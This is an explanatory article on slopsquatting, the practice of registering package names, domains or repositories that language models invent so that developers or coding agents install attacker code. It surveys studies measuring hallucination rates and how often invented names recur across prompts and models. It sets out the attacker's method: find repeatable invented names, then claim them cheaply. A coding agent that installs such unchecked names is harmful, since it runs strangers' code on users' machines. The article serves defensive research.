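# How attackers exploit predictable AI errors: invented packages, web addresses and code repositories

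## What turns a model's mistake into a security weakness?

Slopsquatting means registering a software package under a name that a language model invented, so that anyone who follows the model's advice installs what the registrant put there. A package is reusable software that a developer installs by name, usually from a public service called a package registry. The two largest registries are PyPI, for the programming language Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Language models write a great deal of new code, and some of the packages it calls for do not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five recent models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of their package mentions were hallucinated, meaning that the named package did not exist when the model answered.

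An outsider can exploit a model's mistake by taking a name the model got wrong and creating something real under that name. This can be done with packages, with web domains (phantom squatting), and with resources that coding agents fetch (hallusquatting), such as code repositories and skills, which are ready-made instructions that extend what an agent can do. A coding agent is a model that uses tools to write code, run commands and install software with little or no human review.

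### How a model comes to write a name that does not exist

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small steps:

P(t₁, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

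A model generates a package name a few tokens at a time, like the rest of the sentence, and this process does not include checking a registry. If the training text contains many package names that join a product to a programming language, the model can assign a high probability to a new name of that kind even if nobody has published a package under it. Developers can connect a model to a search tool or a package list. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) judge in *Package Hallucinations* that such additions have made these errors much rarer but have not eliminated them.

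The software usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the most likely token to about 78%. A temperature of 2 lowers it to about 47% and raises the least likely to 19%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025), written for the security company Socket, summarises experiments in which higher temperatures produced more invented packages. But a low temperature does not solve the problem, because when an invented name is the most likely continuation, the model gives that name more reliably.

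Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns the statistics of a large body of text. Sorting statements into valid and invalid is easier than producing valid ones, and the paper proves that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting them. A model can learn to sort spellings well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023), proves a minimum error rate for such arbitrary facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

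Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores better than one that abstains.

Package names are probably partly predictable, like spelling, and partly arbitrary, like birthdays. Naming conventions make certain names look right, but only the registry's list shows which ones are real. The conventions matter for security because they can lead separate guesses to the same wrong name. Churilov suggests this is one reason models from competing companies invent some of the same packages.

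### What happens during an installation

To install a package, a developer types a command that ends in the package's name. A program called a package manager sends the name to the registry, downloads whatever is there under exactly that name, along with any other packages it depends on, and puts everything on the developer's machine. If nobody has registered the name, the registry returns an error and the command fails.

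Package registries do not vouch for the packages they deliver. Churilov notes that anyone with an email address can register packages on PyPI and npm, that uploads are free, and that neither registry reviews a first upload. By July 2026, PyPI held about 857,000 package names and npm about 4.2 million. Criminals also benefit from this openness. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 245,000 malicious packages in open-source registries in 2023.

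Installing a malicious package can run its code before the developer has used the package. According to *the stages of package installation* (2026), an idealised installation process would run such code only in its fifth and sixth stages, where a sandbox could contain it, but almost no common package manager works this way. In Python, the risk depends on the package's format. A package distributed as source code may run an arbitrary script during installation, according to *Use “pip install” safely*, which recommends accepting only prebuilt packages where possible.

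npm long ran installation scripts from packages automatically, a default that GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) set out to end. Version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, runs them only if the developer has allowed them. This removes the quickest route for an attacker. The rest of the package's code still runs once the developer's own program loads it, which is normally the reason for installing a package in the first place.

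### Older attacks on confused names

Attackers exploited mistaken names long before language models wrote code. In what security researchers call package confusion, someone publishes a malicious package under a name that people will mistake for that of another package. Spracklen and colleagues report more than 1,200 documented attacks over six years.

Typosquatting is the best-known form. The attacker registers a name one or two keystrokes away from a popular package's and waits for a developer to mistype it. The command then succeeds when it should have failed, and the developer may notice nothing. Each typo is one person's accident, and the squatted name has to resemble a real one, so defenders can look for near matches.

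Dependency confusion works even when every package name in a company's files is correct. *Dependency Confusion* (2021) explains that companies often keep internal packages on a private registry and refer to them by name, just as they do public ones. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan exploited package managers that check both private and public registries by publishing packages on the public registries under the names of companies' internal packages. Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains that the attack worked because the public copies had higher version numbers, so the companies' systems took them for updates and installed them in place of the internal packages. Dozens of companies were affected, including Apple and Microsoft. The weakness was the assumption that a name refers to the same package on both registries, and Birsan's main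 task was finding out the internal names.

### What changes when the model makes the mistake

In slopsquatting, checking the spelling of a package name does not help, because the developer has copied it exactly as the model gave it, and it need not resemble the name of any real package. Gooding describes this as a shift from the user's mistakes to the AI's.

This helps the attacker in two ways. A typing error misdirects only the person who makes it, while a fault in a model that answers millions of people can send many of them to the same place. The attacker can also find the fault in advance. Spracklen and colleagues assume an adversary who uses the same public models as everyone else, cannot retrain or tamper with them, and can publish packages. Churilov assumes the same. The model recommends the invented package as confidently as it recommends real ones, without the adversary breaking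 into anything or sending the victim a message.

In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen and colleagues compare a model that invents packages to a car navigation system that occasionally directs drivers to an empty field. The error is a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous if someone works out which field it is and waits there.

### When an error becomes exploitable

Attackers can't exploit most of a model's errors. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Someone who believed one of them would be misinformed but would suffer no further harm. Even if the model had answered 3 July every time, an attacker could not take control of that date and use it to target the people who read it.

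Suppose a model recommends a package called NO SUCH PACKAGE (a placeholder that PyPI and npm would reject because it contains spaces). As long as nobody owns the name, the installation fails and the developer loses a minute. Once a stranger has registered it, a developer who follows the same recommendation installs the stranger's code, even though the model has not changed.

An error of this kind becomes a security weakness when four conditions hold together.

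- **The error recurs.** An attacker has to claim the name before the victim receives it, which is pointless if the model never gives that name again. Spracklen and colleagues say as much: one-off inventions would pose a limited threat. In their tests many invented names did come back when they repeated the prompt.
- **An outsider can claim the wrong name.** The rules of the registry decide this. On npm, for instance, an organisation can own a prefix, called a scope, and nobody else can publish under it. Churilov found four invented names that every tested model produced and that no attacker could use, because they fell inside such a scope.
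- **Somebody acts on the answer unchecked.** That somebody may be a person who pastes a command or an agent that runs it.
- **Claiming is cheap.** Registration costs nothing, and Churilov estimates the model fees for a survey as large as the five-model study at about $1,160. An attacker with costs that low can afford to be wrong about most names.

Only some of the things a model invents meet these conditions. *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023) lists web addresses, references, code libraries and functions among the things ChatGPT has made up. A made-up reference wastes the reader's time. A made-up function inside a real package makes the program crash, and only the package's maintainers could add it. But a stranger can publish a library under a made-up name, or take over a made-up web address if its domain is available to buy.

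Unchecked action has the weakest support of the four conditions. Spracklen and colleagues assume that users trust the model fully and install what it names, but they did not measure how many do. They argue that deadlines leave little time for review, and that inexperienced developers increasingly build whole programs from a model's suggestions without reading them closely. Coding agents make the assumption more plausible because they can remove the step at which a person might have hesitated. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) observed agents that guessed the owner of a code repository and then downloaded from the guessed address.

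Looking up a package name in the registry before installing it works well as a precaution only while the name is unclaimed. Once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds and the package appears to be in order, so the check misses the attack. Spracklen and colleagues call it a dangerous misconception that checking names against a list of existing packages solves the problem.

### Where the idea came from

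*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex, tested whether Codex would suggest vulnerable, malicious or typosquatted packages. The researchers judged the likelihood of vulnerable or malicious suggestions "low in aggregate". They also found that, when given the misspelled beginning of the name of a typosquatted package that PyPI had already removed, Codex would complete the name, and they warned that this tendency could help typosquatters. Spracklen and colleagues point out that the assessment did not explicitly consider names that the model invents. The low rating therefore covered only harmful packages that somebody had already published.

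Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, described the attack in June 2023 and called it "AI package hallucination". He asked ChatGPT popular programming questions, looked for recommended packages that nobody had published, and demonstrated the attack with a harmless package of his own. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a follow-up from March 2024, reported that almost 30% of 457 questions produced at least one invented package.

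Lanyado suspected that outdated training data might lead a model to recommend packages that no longer exist. Later evidence offers little support for that explanation. Gooding reports that only 0.17% of the invented names in the study by Spracklen and colleagues matched packages removed from PyPI between 2020 and 2022, and Kalai and colleagues show that models make errors even when their training text contains none.

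Seth Larson, the developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, coined "slopsquatting", the current name for this attack, in April 2025. Andrew Nesbitt, who created the open-source data service Ecosyste.ms, spread it in a post. The word combines "typosquatting" with "slop", the common insult for careless AI output.

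## How often do models invent package names?

Recent models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned in tests that Churilov ran in April 2026. Churilov gave 39,969 programming prompts, half for Python and half for JavaScript, to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models produced 199,840 answers, with five missing. In November 2026 Churilov checked the package names in those answers against the live registries. The share of answers with at least one invented name was lower, between 2.15% and 3.39%.

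### Counting by mention and by answer

Suppose a model receives 100 questions and mentions 80 packages, since many questions need none. Four of the 80 do not exist, and each appears in a different answer. The hallucination rate is 5% per mention (4 of 80) and 4% per answer (4 of 100). Now suppose another model refuses 25 of the questions but otherwise behaves the same way. It mentions 60 packages and invents three. Its rate per mention is still 5%. Its rate per answer is only 3%, even though the code it writes is no more reliable.

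Similarly, GPT-5.4-mini had the worst rate per mention but the best rate per answer, because it refused 31.51% of the prompts. Churilov counts any response without usable code as a refusal, including an empty one or the word "none", so some refusals may have been sensible replies to questions that needed no code. Dividing each model's rate per answer by the share of prompts it did not refuse moves GPT-5.4-mini to the middle of the group.

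| Model | Invented, per mention | Invented, per answer | Refusals | Per answer, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

The rate per answer is closer to what a user experiences. The rate per mention is better for comparing models, because refusals do not lower it. The differences between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini on that measure are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than every other model, including the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Churilov has no explanation for this.

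### Earlier measurements

The early figures were much higher. In March 2024 Lanyado reported rates of 24.2% for GPT-4, 22.2% for GPT-3.5, 29.1% for a model from Cohere and 64.5% for Google's Gemini Pro. He asked only "how to" questions, covering five programming languages, and told the models to admit when they did not know. Spracklen and colleagues then tested the same two OpenAI models and found that 4.05% of GPT-4's Python package names and 5.76% of GPT-3.5's were invented.

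Much of this gap may come from different denominators. Lanyado's original 2023 figure counted questions that produced at least one invented package, and the 2024 percentages appear to do the same. If a model names five packages per answer and each has an independent 5% chance of being invented, about 23% of its answers (1 − 0.95⁵) contain at least one invention. Lanyado also included Go and .NET, for which all four models invented many names. Attackers could not have claimed many of these, because the Go names pointed to web addresses that often already had an owner, and the .NET registry reserves certain prefixes for companies such as Microsoft.

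Spracklen and colleagues ran the first large survey. They tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024, two of them in Python only, and collected 576,000 code samples. The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source models. The highest rate was 35.71%, for CodeLlama 7B in JavaScript.

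That gap is probably due more to size than to openness. Most of the open models had between 1 and 34 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form suited to ordinary hardware. DeepSeek V3.2 is also open but far larger, and its rate in Churilov's survey, 4.80% per mention, falls among those of the commercial models.

Raising the temperature within its usual range, from 0 to 1, made OpenAI's models only slightly more likely to invent packages. At 2, the maximum, GPT-4 invented 8.9% of its packages and GPT-3.5 invented 31.8%.

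*Importing Phantoms* (2025) tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust and found rates from 0.22% to 46.15%, counted by prompt. Models that scored higher on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, tended to invent fewer packages. The correlation was −0.79, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decrease. Larger models also did better. Spracklen and colleagues saw a similar pattern, and noticed that the models with the lowest rates recommended fewer distinct packages, mostly well-known ones.

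Models that invent fewer packages don't always write better code, though. When Spracklen and colleagues retrained two models to invent fewer packages, both wrote worse code than before. The correlation is also based on only 11 models, too few to separate the effect of coding skill from that of model size or training data quality.

Churilov concludes that the models of 2026 are about level with the best commercial models of 2024, but this is only roughly true. The comparison uses the best 2024 result, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, which covers only Python. Including the model's JavaScript results raises it to 3.76%. All five newer models did worse than GPT-4 Turbo in Python, where invented names made up 4.38% to 5.95% of their package mentions, but better in JavaScript, at 1.67% to 2.93% compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 4.00%.

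### How researchers detect an invented name

Researchers have to extract the package names from a model's answer and then check whether each package existed, and they can make mistakes at either step.

An installation command names its package directly, but Spracklen and colleagues found such commands in only about 7% of the output. Programs more often contain import statements, which load a module, a piece of code inside a package. The module's name can differ from the package's. For example, developers install the machine-learning package scikit-learn but import it as sklearn.

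To get around this, Spracklen and colleagues asked each model two more questions, which packages its code needed and which packages would be useful for the original task. Nearly all their data came from the replies. Only 1,381 of GPT-4 Turbo's 76,313 Python names came from installation commands. Churilov instead took names directly from the installation commands and import statements in the models' answers. The 2024 rates therefore mostly describe what models recommend when asked for a list, while the 2026 rates describe what they put into programs.

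The name in an import statement can differ from the package's own name, so earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as inventions. The current version excludes names that belong to real packages, using a published table of about 1,157 import names. It still counts a name as invented if a model also gave it in an installation command, where only the package's own name is correct.

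The earlier versions relied on package lists that predated the experiment, so real packages published in the meantime looked invented. Checking late can make an invented name look real, because somebody may have registered it after the model gave it. Churilov now compares each package's creation date with the time of the answer. He counts a name as absent only if two separate ways of querying the registry both fail to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

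These corrections reduced the number of apparent inventions by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 names Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 broke the registries' naming rules, so nobody could have published them. The remaining 12 were unresolved cases and a spelling variant. The invention rates of all five models fell by about a fifth.

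Some false alarms probably remain. Ember, a JavaScript framework, ships many modules inside its main package, so a program can correctly import them even though they have no packages of their own. Churilov's table of import names covers only Python, so four Ember names still count as inventions. They account for 148 mentions, about 2% of the total. The table also misses rarer Python packages. Churilov did not extract names from requirements files, which list the packages a project needs, or from the commands of several popular package managers, which lowers the measured rates.

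Another source of false alarms is Python's standard library, a set of modules such as "os" and "math" that come with Python and do not appear on PyPI. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight small models and found that counting these modules as inventions raised the Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3% of names. With one of the methods they tried for reducing errors, the difference reached 9.4 percentage points.

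Djire and colleagues argue that this mistake inflated the rates in earlier studies. It does not affect Churilov's rates, because a search of the names counted as invented found none from the standard library. It is unclear how much the mistake affected the 2024 survey.

Researchers need a different test for languages with no central registry, such as Go. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), a study of Go installation commands, treats a package as invented if its web address cannot be reached. This test could wrongly count real packages as invented if their repositories are private or temporarily offline.

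Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because existence checks miss any invented name that an attacker has already registered. A false alarm in a study can still lead to harm in practice. A developer whose program stops because a module is missing may try to install a package with the module's name, and a stranger could own that package.

### Differences between programming languages

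In the 2024 survey, all 14 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested in both languages invented package names more often in JavaScript than in Python. The average rate was 21.3% in JavaScript and 15.8% in Python. But in 2026, all five models that Churilov tested invented names more often in Python, where their rates per mention were 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points higher.

Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming style more thoroughly. Python package names mix several styles and often differ from the module's name, which gives a model more ways to produce a plausible but wrong name. Nobody has tested this explanation.

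How the names were extracted may explain part of the reversal. *Importing Phantoms* also took names from import statements, and JavaScript had the lowest average rate of its three languages as early as January 2025. Djire and colleagues asked for lists of packages, as the 2024 survey mostly did, and found no consistent order between the two languages. Three of their eight models did worse in Python, four did worse in JavaScript, and one had the same rate in both.

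But in the 2024 data, the installation commands, which depend less on how the researchers asked, also had a higher rate of invented packages for JavaScript than for Python. GPT-4 Turbo invented 8.92% of the packages in its npm commands and 3.77% of those in its Python commands. So the models probably did change, though it is hard to say by how much.

Models, at least small ones, invent package names more often for less widely used languages. Pooling the counts that Djire and colleagues report shows that 24.7% of names were invented for Python, 28.4% for JavaScript, 38.2% for Ruby and 43.6% for Rust. One possible reason is that Ruby and Rust have smaller registries, so a plausible guess is less likely to match a real package.

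### What the user asks for

Churilov reused the prompts from Spracklen and colleagues' 2024 survey. About half are questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. A language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages.

The kind of prompt that leads to more invented package names has also changed. In 2024, Stack Overflow questions led to more than machine-written prompts did in 29 of the 30 tests, each pairing a model with a language. In 2026, machine-written prompts led to more for every model, with pooled rates of about 5% of mentions, compared with 2% to 3% for Stack Overflow questions.

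Churilov suggests that machine-written prompts differ more from the models' training data. That does not explain why the same prompts gave lower rates in 2024, but a difference in procedure might. When Spracklen and colleagues asked which packages would help with a task, they required the reply to begin with a package name. Many Stack Overflow questions need no package, so this requirement may have led models to name one anyway. Churilov's method records nothing in such cases.

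In both surveys, models invented more package names when asked about newer topics. Spracklen and colleagues compared questions and packages that were popular in 2023 with older ones. In Python, all 16 models did worse on the recent topics, with invention rates about 10% higher on average. Churilov's five models show the same pattern in both kinds of prompt, although their training data almost certainly extends well past 2023, so an early training cutoff probably doesn't explain it. More likely, people have written less about newer packages, so models have fewer examples to learn from.

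Users can also introduce the error themselves. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into their prompts, hallucination rates rose by up to 45 percentage points. For Ruby, the rates reached 80.9% to 95.2% of names. A person who misremembers a package's name and asks a small model how to use it may therefore get instructions for a package that does not exist.

The choice of prompts also affects how many different invented names researchers find. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes HFuzzer, an automated testing tool that generated more varied coding tasks than an earlier tool and triggered more unique invented names. The rate measured on a fixed set of prompts may differ from the rate in everyday use.

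The 2026 models may also have seen the reused prompts in training, since Spracklen and colleagues published them in January 2025. Churilov notes that this would make the measured rates too low, but did not write new prompts to check.

### Smaller models

Churilov's survey leaves out the small models that people run on their own computers. Djire and colleagues asked eight of these, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. The models invented between 16.1% and 47.9% of the names, so the high rates of 2024 persist among models of this size.

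Within a family of models, larger models invented package names much less often. The rate fell from 39.2% to 20.9% between the smaller and larger DeepSeek models, from 38.2% to 18.4% for Google's Gemma, and from 47.9% to 27.6% for Alibaba's Qwen. The pattern did not hold across families. Llama 3.1, the largest of the eight models, invented 29.7% of its package names, while the slightly smaller Mistral had the lowest rate of all.

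These percentages pool all the names a model gave, so prompts that produced longer lists count for more. Djire and colleagues also averaged the rates for individual prompts. For the smallest Qwen model in Rust, the pooled rate is 63.1% and the average per prompt is 39.8%. The pooled rate is higher because the model's longer lists tended to contain a larger share of invented names, so it overstates the rate for a typical request.

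### Coding agents

All the rates so far describe models answering from memory. A coding agent can search the web, read documentation or try an installation and see it fail, so it may catch an invented name. There is much less evidence on how often agents catch these names.

The most direct test comes from the security company Trend Micro. In *Slopsquatting*, Park gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models without agent tools. Most answers contained no invented packages, but tasks that combined several new libraries often produced two to four. Park then ran the ten worst tasks by hand on three coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex invented about half as many packages as the models without tools. Cursor, which Park had connected to live search and documentation tools, still invented some packages, but the fewest of all.

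This is weak evidence for a halving. Tasks selected because they went badly tend to go better on the next attempt, even if nothing has improved. Park's appendix also includes five tasks on which an agent failed, and in three of them the instructions already included every package that turned out to be missing. An agent should ideally notice a user's mistake, but repeating one is a different failure from inventing a name. At least one name that the plain models appeared to invent was the correct import name of a real package.

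The number of invented packages depends on how often agents add packages, as well as how often they invent names. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents added a new package to the project's list of dependencies in only 1.3% of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The share was 2.8% for Python and 6.1% for C#. If 5% of the added packages were invented, with one package per pull request, about one pull request in 1,500 overall would contain an invented package.

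That calculation leaves out part of the risk. A pull request contains only the finished work, and an agent may install and discard several packages while producing it. If an invented name fails to install, the agent will often replace it before submitting the pull request. But if an attacker has registered the name, installing the package may run malicious code, even if the package never reaches the pull request.

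## How predictable are the invented names?

An attacker gains little from a name that a model invents only once. To measure how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues randomly sampled 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. They found that 43% of the names appeared in all ten runs, while 39% never appeared again.

### Repeating the same prompt

The paper also reports that 58% of the names came back more than once. This includes the 43% that came back every time, so it is wrong to add the two figures or to say that 58% came back in every run. These mistakes are easy to make because a later passage shortens the result to "58% are repeated within 10 iterations". The middle two rows of this table follow from the published figures by subtraction.

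| Times the name came back in ten runs | Share of names |
|---|---|
| Never | 39% |
| Once | about 3% |
| Two to nine times | about 15% |
| Ten times | 43% |

When a prompt is repeated, most invented names are either almost certain to return or very unlikely to. The results clustered at these two extremes for every model tested. If every name had an even chance of returning in each run, about two thirds would have come back four to six times, and only one in a thousand every time.

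The test procedure may have made this pattern more pronounced. In their main survey, Spracklen's team had the models write code at a temperature of 0.7 but asked for package names at 0.01. At 0.01, a token with a 51% chance against a 49% alternative is chosen about 98% of the time, so a model answers the same question almost identically each time. If the repeat test used the same settings, a name that the model gave in response to the task itself would recur in nearly every run, but a name that depended on the program it had just written could disappear when it wrote a different one. At ordinary chatbot temperatures, more names would probably recur in only some runs.

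Some prompts repeatedly lead models to invent package names at ordinary temperatures. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, ran roughly 5,000 of the 2024 survey's prompts five times each at a temperature of 0.7, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 609 to 1,134 prompts produced an invented name in at least three of the five answers. A prompt counted even if the invented names differed from one answer to the next.

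The ten-repeat test covered only Python and four models, and it repeated each prompt word for word. Real users phrase the same request in different ways, and the test did not measure how often those different wordings produce the same invented name.

### Overlap between models

A name is more useful to an attacker if several models invent it. But in the 2024 survey, 81% of the distinct invented Python names each came from only one of the 16 models. Spracklen and colleagues found this surprising because the 16 included several models from the same families, which presumably shared much of their training data.

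*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) also found little overlap between models. Li and Gao gave two OpenAI models and two versions of Meta's Llama about 105,000 Stack Overflow questions covering five programming languages. The average overlap was 0.62% for invented packages, 0.98% for invented GitHub accounts and 0.70% for invented web domains. Package overlap was higher within a model family, at 6.02% for the OpenAI models and 11.13% for the Llama models. Li and Gao suggest that related models share training data. If the 0.62% counts only names that all four models gave, part of the difference is arithmetic, because four lists can't share more entries than any two of them do.

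The 2026 survey found much more agreement. Churilov identified 104 universal hallucinations, meaning invented names that all five models produced. Of these, 88 were Python names and 16 were JavaScript. Another 128 names came from four of the five models.

The universal names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names that the five models invented, but 42% of the mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Each appeared 26 times on average, compared with fewer than two for the other names. So the errors that models share are also the ones users are most likely to see.

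Churilov also compared the models in pairs, using a measure called Jaccard similarity. It divides the number of names that two models have in common by the number of distinct names that they invented between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two models each invent five names and two of the names are the same. Together they have invented eight distinct names, so the similarity is 2/8, or 0.25. The similarity is 0 if the models share no names and 1 if their lists are identical. The ten pairs of 2026 models averaged 0.219. For two lists of equal length, that means about 36% of the names on each list also appear on the other.

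The most similar pair was DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.342, although they come from different companies. Anthropic's two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.176, close to the lowest value of 0.173. In this group, at least, coming from the same company did not make two models' errors more alike.

The two surveys measured different things, so their results do not establish that models have converged since 2024. Most invented names can be unique to one model even when a sizeable set is common to all. Suppose five models each invent 500 names, of which 100 are common to all five and 400 are unique to that model. Of the 2,100 distinct names, 95% are invented by only one model each, yet every pair of models shares 100 names and has a Jaccard similarity of 0.11.

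The number of models matters too, because with 16 models, a name invented by one has 15 chances to turn up in another but is much less likely to turn up in all of them. The two surveys also tested models of different sizes and collected the names differently. To find out whether models' errors have become more alike, researchers would have to extract the names from both groups of models in the same way and apply the same measure.

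### What the names look like

Researchers test whether invented names are mostly misspellings of real ones, which defenders could catch with the tools they already use against typosquatting. The test uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one name into another. For example, "colour" and "color" are one edit apart.

Spracklen and colleagues counted the edits separating each of 76,489 distinct invented Python names from the nearest real package name. They found that 13.4% were within two edits, 37.9% were three to five edits away, and 48.6% were six or more away. About a fifth of all the names were at least ten edits from any real name. Most of the invented names were new combinations that a spelling check would not connect to an existing package.

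The universal names of 2026 are much closer to the names of registered packages. Churilov found that 54 of the 104 were a single edit from a registered package, and that these 54 accounted for 58% of the universal names' mentions. Eighty-one of the 104, or 78%, were within two edits, compared with 13.4% in 2024.

This doesn't show that invented names in general have become more similar to real ones. The 2024 figure covers every invented name that any model produced, however rarely, while the 2026 figure covers only those that all five models produced. Near misses of well-known packages may be errors that several models are likely to share.

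PyPI has also grown by about half since the earlier study, when it held about 573,000 packages, so any plausible name now has more real neighbours. Short names are likely to have neighbours by chance, because about 230 strings of lowercase letters are within one edit of a four-letter name and many thousands are within two. Churilov stopped using the two-edit limit for this reason. Even the one-edit result would be easier to interpret with a baseline, such as the share of random names of the same length that are one edit from a real package.

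In Rust, near misses seem to be common. Excluding confusions with module names, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* finds that 40.8% of invented names were within two edits of a real package, and 86.5% within five. In about a third of cases, the nearest real name contained a hyphen that the invented name lacked. The study contrasts these results with the 2024 figures for Python, but it counts every occurrence of a name, while the Python study counts each distinct name once. If frequently invented names tend to be closer to real ones, as the universal names suggest, this difference explains part of the contrast.

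Some invented names exist in another language's registry. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages on npm, while eight other registries together accounted for less than 1%. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because npm had almost nine times as many names as PyPI. In the Rust study, 38.9% of the invented names that occurred more than ten times came from other languages or from platforms such as Windows and Android. This figure excludes module names.

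Other invented names come from words in the prompt. Li and Gao used BERT, an older language model, to measure how similar in meaning each invented name was to each word in the prompt. For 51.5% to 56.8% of the names, depending on which model invented them, at least one word in the prompt had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Between 5.1% and 11.3% of the names scored exactly 1, which they interpret as the model using a word from the prompt as the package name.

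This makes some names easier to guess, but it is weaker evidence about how models invent them. Developers usually name real packages after what the packages do, so a correct recommendation would often resemble a word in the question too. Without the same measurement for real packages, it is hard to say whether invented names resemble the prompt more closely than real ones do.

Some mistakes also reflect a registry's naming format. PHP packages have two-part names, starting with the publisher's name. When Li and Gao asked GPT-4o-mini to recommend a single package, 61% of the PHP names it gave were incomplete. Go packages often have a code repository's address as their name. The models in *Secure or Suspect?* usually chose a website that hosts Go packages, but more than half of the GitHub addresses they produced did not exist.

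### Why the same errors recur

For many prompts, the invented name is apparently among the most likely continuations. Random token choice cannot explain a name that returns ten times out of ten. Spracklen and colleagues also tried settings that discard unlikely tokens before the software picks one. If invented names came mainly from unlikely tokens, these settings should have made them rarer, but the hallucination rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average across four models.

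Missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. The same researchers showed models real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four models were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own output. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid. A model can therefore recommend a package that it would label as invented if asked about it separately.

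Confusion between modules and packages has the best direct support among the proposed causes. Module names appear in the import statements of many real programs, so different models can learn the same names and then mistake them for package names. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, 45% of the apparent inventions were module names. Models also agreed on these names more often than on other inventions. The average Jaccard similarity between pairs of models was about 0.44 for module names and 0.16 for other inventions, and 55% of the distinct module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the others.

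These Rust figures may exaggerate the effect. The study treats the first part of a path in the code as a package name, but in Rust that part can also be an ordinary data type. Correct code could therefore look like an error that all the models share. Five of the ten most frequent "inventions" are a standard type with a stray letter in front, which looks more like an extraction fault than a mistake by six different models.

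Similarly, 26 of the 121 Python names on the universal list in Churilov's earlier data came only from correct imports, which the current version excludes. The models' agreement on those 26 names shows how consistently different models reproduce module names. Some of the 88 Python names still on the list may also be module names that a model put in an installation command, but Churilov does not report how many.

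Churilov proposes two broader explanations for the universal names. One is that companies train their models on similar public text, including tutorials that refer to a package by its module name or an informal name. The other is that models extend naming conventions too far, as with the Ember modules, whose names look like those of separate npm packages. If either is right, correcting one company's model will not stop its competitors' models from giving the same names.

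No one has tested either explanation directly. Li and Gao's higher overlap within families fits the idea of shared training text, but the low similarity between the two Claude models fits it less well. Churilov could not tell whether DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had learned from the same text or had arrived at the same names by following the same conventions.

The wording of the question also has a large effect. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests, many of them impossible because they named a package or feature that did not exist. Differences between prompts explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models. On 33 of the prompts, at least 16 models accepted the false premise. Overall, the models accepted 94% of fictional package names with ordinary spelling but caught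 86% of misspelled real names.

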